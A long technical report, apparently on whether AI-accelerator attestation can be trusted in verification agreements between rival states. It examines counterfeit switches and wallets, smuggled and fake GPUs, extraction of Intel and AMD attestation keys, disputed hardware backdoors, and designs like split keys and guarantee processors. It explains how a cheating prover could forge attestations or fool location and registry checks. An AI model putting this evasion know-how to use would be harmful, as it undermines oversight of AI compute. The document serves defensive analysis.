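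Counterfeit B had a more expensive version of the same modification. Its makers redesigned the circuit board and replaced the memory chip with an unknown component, whose markings they had removed with a laser. Janushkevich concludes that they either had access to Cisco's design files or had invested heavily in reproducing the board.

The software file stored on Counterfeit A had the same hash as Cisco's official copy, so it would have passed a check of the stored file. But the switch ran different code from what it had measured, and a trojan in an accelerator's firmware-loading circuits might do the same. The counterfeiters did this with ordinary components on a circuit board and did not need to alter the silicon.

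Janushkevich concludes with reasonable confidence that neither switch contained a backdoor. The patches served only to bypass authenticity checks, which fits a profit motive. The conclusion seems firmer for Counterfeit A, because the team could not analyse the contents of the unknown chip in Counterfeit B, which appeared to be encrypted.

### The wallet with a replaced chip

In 2023, the security firm Kaspersky reported a case in which the counterfeiters did want a backdoor. The victim owned a counterfeit Trezor Model T, a small device that stores the private key to a cryptocurrency account. Someone transferred out almost $30,000, by Kaspersky's estimate, while the wallet was not plugged into a computer.

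The victim had bought the wallet through a classifieds website. According to Kaspersky's *Case study*, the holographic stickers were undamaged and every function worked. Inside, investigators found glue and double-sided tape instead of the factory's ultrasonic bonding, and a different microcontroller with traces of soldering around it. The start-up software reported version 2.0.4, which Trezor had never released. According to the project's change history, Trezor skipped that number because of fake devices.

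The counterfeiters had made three changes to the software. They removed the checks on its signature and on the chip's protection settings. They replaced the random phrase that generates a new wallet's key with one of 20 phrases they already knew. And if the owner added a password, the wallet used only its first character. That left 64 possibilities, counting all special characters as one and including no password at all, so the thieves had to try at most

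20 × 64 = 1,280 combinations.

The weakness resembles Becker's altered random number generator, but the wallet's counterfeiters did not need a foundry's help because they could replace the whole chip.

Trezor replied that a genuine wallet warns its owner if someone installs unofficial software. That protects owners whose wallet still has its original chip, but on the fake, the counterfeiters had replaced the chip that gives the warning. A remote verifier with a certificate for the original chip would be harder to fool, provided the counterfeiters could not copy that chip's key.

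### Fake graphics cards and genuine accelerators

High GPU prices have attracted cruder fraud. TechSpot's *Scammers are selling fake RTX 4090 graphics cards with plastic GPU dies* (2026) reports that a Chinese hardware dealer paid 1,500 yuan (about $221) for a second-hand RTX 4090, an NVIDIA gaming card. The GPU was a piece of plastic marked with the correct model number and a code implying that NVIDIA had made it in 2030. The memory chips were also fake.

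Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* describes a more careful fake from October 2026. The buyer knowingly bought a bare circuit board to repair, without a cooler, and so could not easily test it before paying. A Russian repair specialist found a realistic imitation GPU and dummy memory on the board.

Remarked cards are a little closer to the attestation problem than plastic fakes, which cannot sign anything. TechSpot also reports that a technician in China received four RTX 4090 cards for repair and found that three contained older RTX 3080 or 3090 chips. Such a card may work well enough to fool a buyer for a while, but it would have no certificate for the model on its label.

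There appears to be no publicly documented case of a counterfeit or remarked data-centre accelerator, such as a fake H100. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because black-market buyers would have good reason not to complain in public.

The documented cases involve genuine accelerators with false paperwork. *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes US prosecutions covering chips from the A100 to the B200. Front companies bought the hardware legally from American suppliers, named buyers who never took delivery, and had brokers in Southeast Asia redirect the chips to China. Prosecutors have charged eleven people, two of whom have pleaded guilty. Because the chips were genuine, they should have passed attestation at every stop.

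Chips are also recycled. GamersNexus' *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025) found independent repair shops in China salvaging valuable chips from dead boards of GPUs that the United States bars from export there. If the salvaged part is the GPU itself, its fused key goes with it, so a verifier who had crossed that accelerator off a list because its board failed could wrongly assume it no longer worked.

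### Attestation keys that researchers have extracted

A copied key is more useful to a cheating prover than any of these counterfeits. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from AMD and Intel processors, though the documented cases involve CPUs rather than accelerators.

AMD computes each chip's attestation key from a secret seed and the firmware version:

key_version = *f*(seed, version),

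where *f* is a one-way function, meaning that nobody can work backwards from the result. If a thief steals the key for one version, AMD can release new firmware, and the chip will then have a key the thief cannot calculate. But according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), researchers extracted the seed itself from AMD's Milan generation, using software alone. Whoever holds a chip's seed can compute its key for any version, so new firmware does not help.

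In October 2025, another group announced TEE.fail, an attack that monitors the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The group attacked fully updated Intel servers that had Intel's highest trust status and extracted the key that Intel certifies for each processor. Like the fused device key in an H100, this key can certify new attestation keys.

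Chuang and colleagues describe using TEE.fail to extract a signing key from a program running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers. This is serious for the program's owner, but the key does not let anyone forge AMD's attestations. Some accounts overstate the result, including the security blog Unmitigated Risk, which lists AMD attestation keys among those extracted.

The researchers presented a valid attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in one computer as if it came from a different computer, and they did not extract a key from the GPU either. This worked because the GPU's report did not prove which computer it was in, and the CPU's report, which should have supplied that link, was forged. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers' conclusion that an attacker could run AI workloads without any of the protections the attestation was meant to guarantee.

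### What the holder of a key can claim

With the Intel key, Chuang and colleagues could sign any report they liked, including one that presented an unprotected computer as a protected one.

Each false report still carries the identity of the processor that the key came from, so the prover cannot use one stolen key to invent new processors. If the verifier notices repeated identities, faking reports for 1,000 processors would take 1,000 keys. Extracting that many may not be very hard. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an Ethereum research forum post, gives 15 minutes. Even at 15 minutes each, one technician could get through 1,000 machines in about six working weeks.

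*TEE.fail* (2025) reports Intel's position that its technology is not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Chuang and colleagues write that Intel told them it cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Schneier objects that secure enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access.

The forum post describes the armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. These would stop a stranger from attaching equipment to a server, but in an agreement between rivals the prover employs the guards, so they would not protect against the prover. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, acknowledges that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access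 and would need significant hardening before governments relied on them.

### How makers revoke keys

A maker revokes a key by adding its certificate to a public list, which verifiers download and check. The TEE.fail researchers put a bot online that produced fake attestations signed with a genuine Intel key. Intel responded by updating its revocation lists and asked verifiers to use a list refreshed after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. The sample verification tool supplied with the bot contained an older copy of the list, so it continued to accept the fakes.

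An out-of-date list is easy to update. But Intel knew which key to revoke only because the researchers had publicized what they were doing, whereas a cheating prover would keep its copied keys secret.

If a maker knows that a type of processor is vulnerable but not which keys have leaked, it can reject every key from the old firmware and require an update. This approach fails when the seed has leaked, as on Milan, or when the weakness is in the hardware. The maker could then revoke the whole generation, but this would disqualify honest owners too. A state with 100,000 affected accelerators could hardly replace them all quickly, so the parties would be under pressure to keep accepting attestations they no longer trusted.

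### Physically unclonable functions

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, accidental differences between chips. For example, some memory cells tend to power up as 0 and others as 1 because their transistors are slightly mismatched. A factory could not deliberately reproduce this pattern in another chip.

A verifier could use the pattern as a fingerprint to detect swapped chips, allowing for some noise in the readings. Suppose a PUF gives 256 bits, and two readings differ in 5% of them if they come from the same chip and in half if they come from different chips. A new reading would then differ from the original in about 13 bits if the chip is the same and about 128 if it has been swapped. If the verifier accepts up to 64 differences, another chip has less than a one in a trillion chance of passing.

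The chip can also correct the errors and turn the pattern into a private key each time it starts. The key isn't stored permanently, so someone who opened the chip while it was switched off would find no key in the fuses. As with other keys generated on the chip, factory staff have no key to copy.

PUFs give a verifier less assurance than the name suggests. A running chip still has to use its key, and the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys that were in use. A saboteur could also replace the PUF with a circuit that computes responses from a secret formula, and those responses would still look random and differ from chip to chip. With some PUF designs, someone who collects enough responses can train a model to predict the rest. A prover can also leave the genuine chip switched on and forward its responses to a different machine, just as Chuang and colleagues borrowed a GPU's attestation.

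Accelerators without a PUF may still differ enough to be told apart. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) identifies a GPU by small variations in the timing of its memory system. The method needs no special hardware or vendor key, so it could work on chips already in service. However, it is intended for customers who rent GPUs, and a prover with full control of the machine might be able to imitate another GPU by delaying its responses.

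### Registries and duplicate keys

A registry of issued keys would list every accelerator the maker has certified, along with its owner, location and status. It could expose several kinds of counterfeit that attestation alone would miss. An overproduced chip's key would not be on the list, a recycled chip might be listed as scrapped, and a smuggled one would be registered to a different owner.

No such list exists for AI chips. CNAS found in 2024 that neither exporters nor US officials could reliably tell who possessed the chips after export. On a smaller scale, Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are drawing up lists of individual processors known to be in secure places, and will withhold secrets from all others.

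A registry is only as trustworthy as whoever adds the entries. If the factory that overproduces chips can also register keys, it can register the surplus. The parties could compare the number of entries with the number of wafers the factory processed and packages it shipped, allowing for defective chips. Copied keys are harder to detect because they match keys already in the registry.

The registry does let a verifier check whether one identity appears in two places. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a computing network that uses a simple version of this check. Once a virtual machine has attested, all its later requests must come from the same internet address, and it must attest again about every 72 minutes. The network would refuse a thief who used the key from another address.

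This works better against a thief than against the chip's owner, who can stop the genuine accelerator from responding and give its address to the substitute machine.

Location checks have the same weakness. CNAS describes a scheme in which a server sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after *t* seconds can be no further away than

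*d* = *ct*/2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 2 milliseconds puts it within 300 kilometres. But the check locates the key, and a prover could leave a copy in the approved data centre and move the accelerator elsewhere.

An inspector on site could at least confirm that the accelerator was present and able to sign a fresh nonce. Visits would have to be repeated, because chips can be moved after an inspection. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to satisfy inspectors, then shipped them to China.

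### Traceability and visual inspection

Traceability means recording every step in a chip's production and delivery. The semiconductor industry association SEMI (2026) summarises a talk in which Daniel O'Loughlin of Qualcomm recommended linking these steps cryptographically, so that nobody could alter the record unnoticed. O'Loughlin also warned that no single company sees the whole chain. A signature on each entry shows who made the entry, but not whether it was true. The smugglers in the US cases had paperwork for every stage, some of it forged and some of it accurately recording a sale that was only a front.

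Checking the outside of a device takes little effort and is sometimes enough to identify a fake. Cisco now uses secure labels and scanners to help buyers do this. Both counterfeit switches lacked the holographic sticker found inside the genuine one, and their port numbers were too white. But the stickers on the fake Trezor were intact, so the presence of a label does little to prove that a device is genuine, and Janushkevich says the same about Cisco's labels.

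Opening the device gives better evidence. Investigators found the added circuit in one switch, the erased markings in the other and the replaced microcontroller in the wallet without imaging any transistors. An inspector could examine an accelerator's circuit board in the same way, ideally comparing it with a photograph of a genuine one. This would not reveal that a key had been copied by monitoring the memory bus, because the prover could remove the monitoring equipment before the inspector arrived.

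## Alleged implants in products on sale

The counterfeiters behind the fake Cisco switches and Trezor wallets added components or replaced whole chips. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of someone maliciously altering the silicon of a product on sale. Christof Paar, who helped design the dopant trojans described earlier, said in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans* (2022) that there were no true hardware trojans in the wild and that all examples came from academia. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, John Hallman of Siemens EDA, which makes chip-design software, agreed that there were no openly documented cases, but said hardware companies are much more secretive than software companies.

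Both statements are about four years old. Three prominent accusations, two older and one newer, have not led to a confirmed silicon trojan either. "Backdoor" can refer to several kinds of change, and an inspection that finds one kind can miss the others.

| Change | How it might get there | Inspection that could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon trojan | A foundry employee edits the layout before the factory makes the masks | Comparing images of the chip with the layout file |
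| Undocumented feature | The designers build in a test mode and don't tell customers | Reviewing the design, or trying unlisted commands on the chip's test port |
| Added board component | A contractor puts an extra chip on the circuit board | Photographs and X-rays of the board, compared with its design |
| Altered firmware | Someone changes the start-up code | Comparing the stored code with the official copy, and reviewing that copy |

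### The hidden key in the ProASIC3

The ProASIC3 is an FPGA made by Actel, later part of Microsemi. eeNews Europe dates its launch to 2005 and lists the Boeing 787 among the aircraft that use it. Customers load their own circuit designs into the chip, and Actel promised that nobody could read them back out. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, Skorobogatov and Woods (2012) reported that they had read designs back out of the chip.

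The researchers used Actel's own software to learn the standard commands for the chip's test port, then tried unlisted ones. One hidden function required a 128-bit key. The power use of the circuit that checked the key revealed very little about it, and they estimate that ordinary equipment would have needed about 2,000 years to extract the key. They extracted it in about a day with a more sensitive instrument of their own. The key let them read out the customer's design and rewrite protected memory. They found the same function in three related product families.

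This is good physical evidence, since other researchers could buy the chip and test it. The dispute was over the function's purpose. Skorobogatov and Woods called it a deliberate backdoor because Actel's design software contained references to it. Those references suggest that Actel knew about the function, but not that the company intended harm.

Microsemi said that the chip had "no designed feature" for getting around a customer's security, according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). The company described the function as a factory test facility that was disabled in shipped chips and opened only with the customer's passcode. The researchers replied that customers had to set a special fuse to get this protection and that Microsemi did not tell them this. *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (Schneier, 2012) reproduces both replies.

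The security researcher Robert Graham suggested in Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012) that both sides could be right, because the chip may have had a higher level of security that many customers did not know they needed to switch on. But he also criticised Microsemi for ignoring the main finding, that the researchers had read data the company had called unreadable.

Some early reports blamed a Chinese factory. Skorobogatov denies making that claim, although he stressed in a letter to government officials that the chip came from China. Graham, whom Schneier quotes, considers it highly improbable that a manufacturer added such a complex function. A manufacturer could more easily flip a bit to re-enable a debugging feature that the designers had turned off.

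In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, a page last changed in February 2013, Skorobogatov reports that Microsemi had since confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. He adds that only a new chip design could remove the weakness. The two sides still appear to agree on what the circuit is but not on whether to call it a backdoor.

Nothing in the case points to sabotage by a foundry. It is still a warning to a verifier, because every one of these chips would have matched its layout file. NVIDIA's attestation reports whether debugging is enabled, but the verifier would need to know that this status covers every test mode in the chip.

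### The Supermicro boards

The physical evidence is much weaker in the case of Supermicro, an American company that had many of its server boards made by contractors in China. *The Big Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2018), an article in Bloomberg Businessweek, reported that testers had found an extra chip, not much bigger than a grain of rice, on Supermicro boards in another company's servers. The article's sources said such chips were inserted at subcontractors' factories in China to let attackers into any network that used the boards. The article said Apple and Amazon had found the chips, but both companies and Supermicro called for a retraction.

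Robertson and Riley (2021), in *The Long Hack*, returned to the subject with more than 50 interviews and described three separate problems.

The first was altered firmware. Six former officials said that in 2010 the Pentagon found servers secretly sending details of its networks to China. Part of the code was in start-up instructions that are hard to erase, and it fetched the rest from unused space in the same memory chip. Investigators reportedly found the code in Supermicro servers from different factories but not in other makers' servers, so they suspected someone had added it at the design stage. If that is right, a server's firmware could contain the code and still match Supermicro's official copy, so it would pass an attestation that used the company's reference values.

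The second allegation also concerned added chips. Four named people supported it: an adviser to two security firms, two corporate security executives and a retired FBI official. All four were repeating what others had told them, and none described examining a board. Their accounts could come from the same few government briefings, so they would be weaker evidence than four independent witnesses. One executive recalled hearing that the chip was blended into the wiring of a multilayered board. If so, an inspector might need X-rays to find it.

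The third allegation is the best confirmed but has the least to do with hardware. In 2014, Intel traced a breach to malware that came with an update from Supermicro's website, though the firmware in the update was unaltered. Intel confirmed on the record that it had found and dealt with a problem on two systems.

Supermicro said that no customer or government agency had ever told it about malicious chips, and that an outside security firm had found none in its products. The company did not answer Bloomberg's question about who chose the samples for testing. Even a fair sample might have missed the chips, since Bloomberg's sources described small batches. If one board in 1,000 had an extra chip, a random sample of 100 boards would miss it about 90% of the time.

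Supermicro (2021) quotes the US National Security Agency as saying it "cannot confirm" the Pentagon incident. Prucková notes in *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)* that Supermicro moved its manufacturing out of China and that some US agencies kept buying its products, reportedly for unclassified work.

Robertson and Riley acknowledge that no customer has admitted finding a malicious chip. Neither article came with a board or laboratory report that outsiders could examine, and nobody appears to have produced one since. Even if all the allegations were true, they would show tampering with boards, firmware and updates, not with silicon.

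Robertson and Riley also cite a less famous case. In 2010, a former manager of a US Marine network centre in Iraq testified in a criminal trial that Lenovo laptops sold to the military contained an added chip that sent data to China. Lenovo said the military had never told it of any such concern. Courtroom testimony is better evidence than an anonymous interview, but here too no hardware is publicly available to examine.

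### China's questions about the H20

The newest dispute concerns the H20, an AI accelerator that NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export restrictions. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks". In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator justified its concern by saying that US lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature.

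The regulator does not appear to have published any test results or images of the chip. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia’s H20 chip over “backdoor” concerns* (2025) points to a bill Representative Bill Foster had proposed in May to require tracking, but such a proposal is poor evidence that the chips already have it.

NVIDIA immediately denied the accusation, and its chief security officer repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and distinguishes hardwired controls from optional software that the customer controls. It provides no evidence that a suspicious customer could check.

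Later events have made that distinction harder to maintain. In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that by the end of November 2026, NVIDIA was requiring non-US companies that rent out GPUs to use the tool to prove where the chips were.

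Foster's bill, now called the Chip Security Act, was still before Congress in mid-November. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company statements and signals from the GPU itself as ways to locate chips under the bill. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. In March, an industry group that includes NVIDIA had called the requirements "potentially infeasible".

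None of this shows that the H20 contains a hidden control. Foster's account concerns what NVIDIA could build, and NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence openly. The Chinese regulator does not appear to have published any finding from its inquiry.

Images of the chip would be of limited use in settling the matter. If NVIDIA had designed in a shutdown function, the function would also be in the layout file, so inspectors would have to understand the design and the firmware. They would also have to consider future updates. NVIDIA's recent GPUs accept only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so the company could in principle add a shutdown function later without any special circuit.

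### Two explanations for the missing cases

Silicon trojans may be rare because attackers have easier options. A saboteur in a foundry needs access to the layout, has to wait for the chips to reach the target, and cannot correct a mistake afterwards, whereas someone attacking software can try again the next day. Matthew Hicks, one of the designers of the A2 trojan, told Semiconductor Engineering that even within chipmaking it is much easier to put a trojan into design code than to add one at the foundry.

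If this explanation is right, people who investigate compromised hardware should mostly find altered firmware, added components and stolen keys. They should continue to find little in the silicon itself, even with better inspection. Trojans might start to appear as software becomes harder to attack, probably first in design code and purchased blocks.

Alternatively, trojans may exist but go unnoticed because few people look for them and a well-made one is hard to detect. If so, discoveries should come mainly from leaks, accidents and new techniques. The ProASIC3 case fits this explanation fairly well, because the researchers found the hidden function with a new instrument seven years after the chip went on sale. But they chose the chip themselves, and searching the test port is better suited to finding test modes than trojans.

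Some trojans may also be hard to demonstrate to others. Hicks described experimental trojans whose trigger depends on the analog quirks of the individual system, so a second laboratory repeating the test on its own machine would see nothing.

Cases could stay secret even after somebody finds them. Bloomberg's sources said that US officials decided in 2013 to let the altered Pentagon servers keep running so that American spies could learn about China's plans. If that is true, a government that discovered a silicon trojan might keep quiet for the same reason.

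The lack of a publicly confirmed case is only weak evidence that hardware trojans are rare, because it would also be likely if they were common but hidden. If the chance of having no confirmed case by now were 99% with rare trojans and 95% with common but hidden ones, someone who began with even odds should move only to about 51 to 49 in favor of trojans being rare.

Inspecting products chosen at random would be more informative. If inspectors examine *n* chip designs, recognise a trojan with probability *d*, and find none, they can be 95% confident that the share of designs with trojans is below roughly

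3/(*nd*).

With 100 designs and a 50% chance of recognising a trojan, the limit is about 6%. That search would be far larger than the four-chip trial by Puschner and colleagues. If the method cannot detect dopant changes at all, *d* is zero for dopant trojans, and no number of clean results sets a limit on them.

Laboratory attacks show how well a trojan works once someone with the right access has decided to build it. They do not show how often real attacks happen, which also depends on how many people have that access and how many of them would choose a trojan over an easier method. Paar counted 17 publications that mentioned hardware trojans or malicious hardware in 2007 and 1,140 in 2021, but these counts measure researchers' interest rather than attackers'.

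Even a reliable rate of implants in ordinary products might not apply to an agreement between rivals. Attestation is meant to reveal altered software, so a prover who wants to cheat has more reason than an ordinary spy to alter the hardware underneath. Hicks likewise argues that attackers generally target the fundamentals on which a security system rests.

### How an unproved accusation can damage an agreement

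Suppose a verifier announces that the prover's accelerators contain a trojan but withholds the evidence to protect an intelligence source. The prover has no good way to clear itself. If it offers chips for inspection, the verifier can say that the prover picked clean ones. Handing over the layout file and source code would give away valuable secrets and still not rule out a change to the dopants. The other parties do not know whether to accept the prover's attestations, and any state that wanted to leave the agreement has an excuse.

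The verifier may also be honest but mistaken. If one chip design in 1,000 contains a trojan, and a test catches 90% of trojans but wrongly flags 1% of clean designs, only about 8% of the designs it flags contain a trojan. An accusation based on a single positive result would therefore usually be false.

In the H20 dispute, China's regulator treated American proposals for location tracking as grounds for suspecting existing chips. Chips that helped verify an agreement by reporting their location or software to a foreign government would invite the same suspicion, even if every party had agreed to the feature. NVIDIA makes a related argument that the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption chip with built-in official access, undermined users' confidence. The parties to an agreement could publish the design of a verification feature, but each would still have to believe that the chip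 contained nothing else.

They could reduce the damage by agreeing in advance how to handle an accusation, including who picks the chips, which laboratory examines them, what the maker must disclose, and whether attestations count in the meantime. Requiring the accuser to produce a chip would help. The ProASIC3 dispute narrowed within a year, probably because both sides could examine the same hardware. The argument over Supermicro's boards continued for years without any hardware the public could examine.

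## Verification designs that do not rest on one trusted chip

An accusation is hard to settle when the evidence comes from a chip that one side distrusts. A verification system would be more robust if it still worked when one of its chips was compromised. People working on nuclear arms control have struggled with the same problem for more than thirty years.

### Electronics for nuclear inspections

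An inspector can confirm that a warhead is real by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal how the warhead is built. The usual answer is an information barrier, a device that takes the measurement, keeps it secret and displays only "pass" or "fail". The warhead's owner must be sure that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that no hidden switch makes it pass a fake. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that no system had yet satisfied both sides, which they blame on a lack of trust in the electronics.

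One proposed processor is the 6502, a 1970s microprocessor that powered many early home computers. It has 4,237 transistors and was made with 8-micrometre features. An H100 has almost 19 million times as many transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. The chip's age also makes sabotage less likely, because a saboteur in the 1970s would have had to foresee an inspection device that nobody had designed.

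Kütt and Glaser built a prototype from an Apple IIe computer, a standard radiation detector and two circuit boards of their own. The program counts gamma rays by energy and sorts the counts into 12 bins. It then compares them with a template recorded from a warhead known to be genuine:

χ² = Σ (*M*_i − *T*_i)²/*T*_i,

where *M*_i is the count in bin *i* for the inspected item and *T*_i is the count in the template. A high total means a poor match. Each measurement ends after 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes at the rate expected in a real inspection.

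The team tested the prototype with small radioactive sources instead of warheads. A cobalt-60 source represented the genuine item, and the same source with a little caesium-137 nearby represented the fake. After 150 measurements of each, the two sets of χ² values were clearly separate. The prototype also recorded essentially the same spectrum as a modern instrument. Its software is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for an inspector to read in full.

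Age and simplicity are reasons to trust a genuine old 6502, but the inspector still has to establish that the chip is genuine and old. A manufacturer still makes 6502s, and a counterfeiter could put a new circuit in a package with an old date code. Kütt and Glaser leave this problem to future work, but suggest comparing X-ray images with the known circuit or finding a way to confirm the chip's age. Imaging a 6502 should be far easier than imaging an accelerator, since the 6502's features are large enough to see with an ordinary infrared lens. But a photograph would not reveal altered dopants. The inspector would also need to check the computer's memory chips and the added boards.

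The 6502 is also much too slow to monitor AI computing. It runs at 1 megahertz and handles 8 bits at a time. Even if it could process a byte every clock cycle, which it can't, keeping up with one 100-gigabit-per-second network link would take 12,500 of them. Verification designs for AI therefore have to get reliable answers from fast chips that nobody can fully inspect.

### Checking an untrusted chip's answers

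*Verifiable ASICs*, a 2016 paper by Wahby, Howald and colleagues, describes a design that pairs two custom chips. A fast chip from an untrusted foundry computes an answer and a mathematical proof that the answer is correct. A slower chip, made by a trusted foundry on older equipment, checks the proof.

The computation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications. The slow chip sends the fast chip random challenges that reduce a claim about the final layer to a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which the slow chip can check itself. If the fast chip gave a wrong answer, its responses would almost certainly be inconsistent at some step. A trojan could still stop the fast chip from answering.

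Most of the overhead falls on the fast chip, because producing the proof takes orders of magnitude more work than the computation itself. The pair outperforms a trusted chip working alone only if the untrusted factory is roughly a decade or more ahead of the trusted one. Even that comparison leaves out the work of preparing some data for the checker in advance.

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, collects comparable figures for AI models. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk. The figures are for zero-knowledge proofs, which also hide the data from the checker. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on an NVIDIA A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words). The pass itself needs about

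2 × 13 billion × 2,048 ≈ 53 trillion operations,

which an A100 running at half its peak speed completes in about a third of a second. The proof therefore took more than 2,000 times as long. That is far too slow for every job but could be acceptable for a small sample.

The TrustGuard design uses a small trusted checker that repeats the main processor's arithmetic and holds back any output until the results match. The prototype checker took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, so engineers might be able to verify it formally. Like the slow chip in *Verifiable ASICs*, the checker helps only a party that trusts its maker.

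### Splitting a key among suppliers

*A Touch of Evil*, a 2017 paper by Mavroudis, Cerulli and colleagues, avoids relying on a single trusted chip by splitting a secret key among chips from different sources. The team built a working device from more than a hundred commercial security chips and reported less than 1% overhead for signing and decryption.

In a simple version with three chips, each chooses its own secret number *d*_i. The private key is the sum

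*d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃ mod *q*,

but no chip ever calculates it. The public key is *d*₁*G* + *d*₂*G* + *d*₃*G*. In a Schnorr signature, a close relative of ECDSA, the signer computes

*s* = *k* + *ed* mod *q*,

where *k* is a fresh secret number and *e* is a public hash of the message and *kG*. Each chip can compute its own part, *s*_i = *k*_i + *ed*_i, and the three parts add up to a valid signature. If *q* is 23 and two corrupt chips hold the shares 7 and 11, the third share could still be anything from 0 to 22, so the thieves know nothing about the total.

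If each of *n* suppliers is corrupt with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker obtains the whole key with probability *p*ⁿ. With *p* at 10%, that is 0.1% for three suppliers and 0.001% for five. But a single bad chip can block signing, and the chance of having at least one rises from 27% with three suppliers to 41% with five. A scheme that needs only two of three chips still works if one does not sign, but an attacker can obtain the key if any two are corrupt, which has a probability of 2.8%.

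Collusion breaks the calculation. Suppose there is a probability *c* that one actor can corrupt every supplier. The risk becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*p*ⁿ.

If *c* is 5%, the risk is 5.1% with three suppliers and 5% with a hundred. Chips with different brand names may come from the same foundry or contain the same purchased blocks. A single government could also order the collusion that Rekhi and colleagues describe. Two rival states are less likely to collude, so using one chip from each would reduce the risk more than adding brands from the same country.

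Splitting the key doesn't ensure that the measurements are true. If all three chips receive the software's hash from the accelerator, a trojan in the accelerator can send them a false hash, and they will jointly sign it. To detect a false hash, the chips need to independently observe what the accelerator is doing.

### A guarantee processor beside each accelerator

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a design, called FlexHEG, in which a guarantee processor monitors an accelerator and a secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The processor could certify, without revealing the model, that a training run stayed below an agreed size, for instance.

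In the strongest version, all data and instructions pass through the guarantee processor's hardware on their way to the accelerator, so the processor can treat the accelerator as a black box. The processor also encrypts whatever leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the fast links between GPUs would take the equivalent of about 3% of an H100's computing power.

Both sides must trust the guarantee processor, so the design moves the root of trust to a smaller chip whose plans can be public. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing those plans and scanning randomly chosen chips. Another option is to use FPGAs, which have a regular structure and can run the same logic in different arrangements, so a saboteur at the factory could not predict where to put a trojan. Or each device could contain three processors from different makers and follow the majority.

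The guarantee processor has to be simple enough to inspect but powerful enough to be useful, and these aims conflict. To repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, it would need about 1/192 of that GPU's computing power. That is modest for a processor but vastly more than a 6502 has.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers what to do if an agreement begins before the available chips have had international scrutiny. Experts from the other side would read the design documents and source code, question each design choice and list flaws to fix in the next generation. Such a review could find a backdoor in the design, but not a change the factory made afterwards.

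Petrie and Aarne mention an existing prototype that measures power use, which is much less than the full design would do. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but estimated that accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones after a manufacturer began work. Replacing each server's network card would be quicker.

The enclosure is another weak point. It could record tampering or respond by destroying the accelerator with a voltage surge. Petrie and Aarne think that states could probably defeat the best current enclosures, though at an unknown cost per device. An accelerator may produce more than a kilowatt of heat, so its enclosure needs openings or pipes that a simpler security device would not need.

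### Verifying manufacture

Baker and colleagues expect security features built into AI chips to give the clearest view of what the chips do, but warn that states might have to replace insecure chips. Appendix A.1 of their report, on securing the full hardware and software stack, covers the open problem of checking a scanned chip layout against the code that describes the design.

Solving it would fill a gap in the electron-microscope trials, which assumed that the layout file was trustworthy. An inspector would have to recover the netlist from the images, then show that it behaves as the code specifies for every input and starting state. Chip designers routinely make a similar comparison with netlists from their own software, but a netlist recovered from images would have no labels, and one misread connection could make a clean chip look altered. Even a perfect match of the wiring would not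 rule out a dopant trojan.

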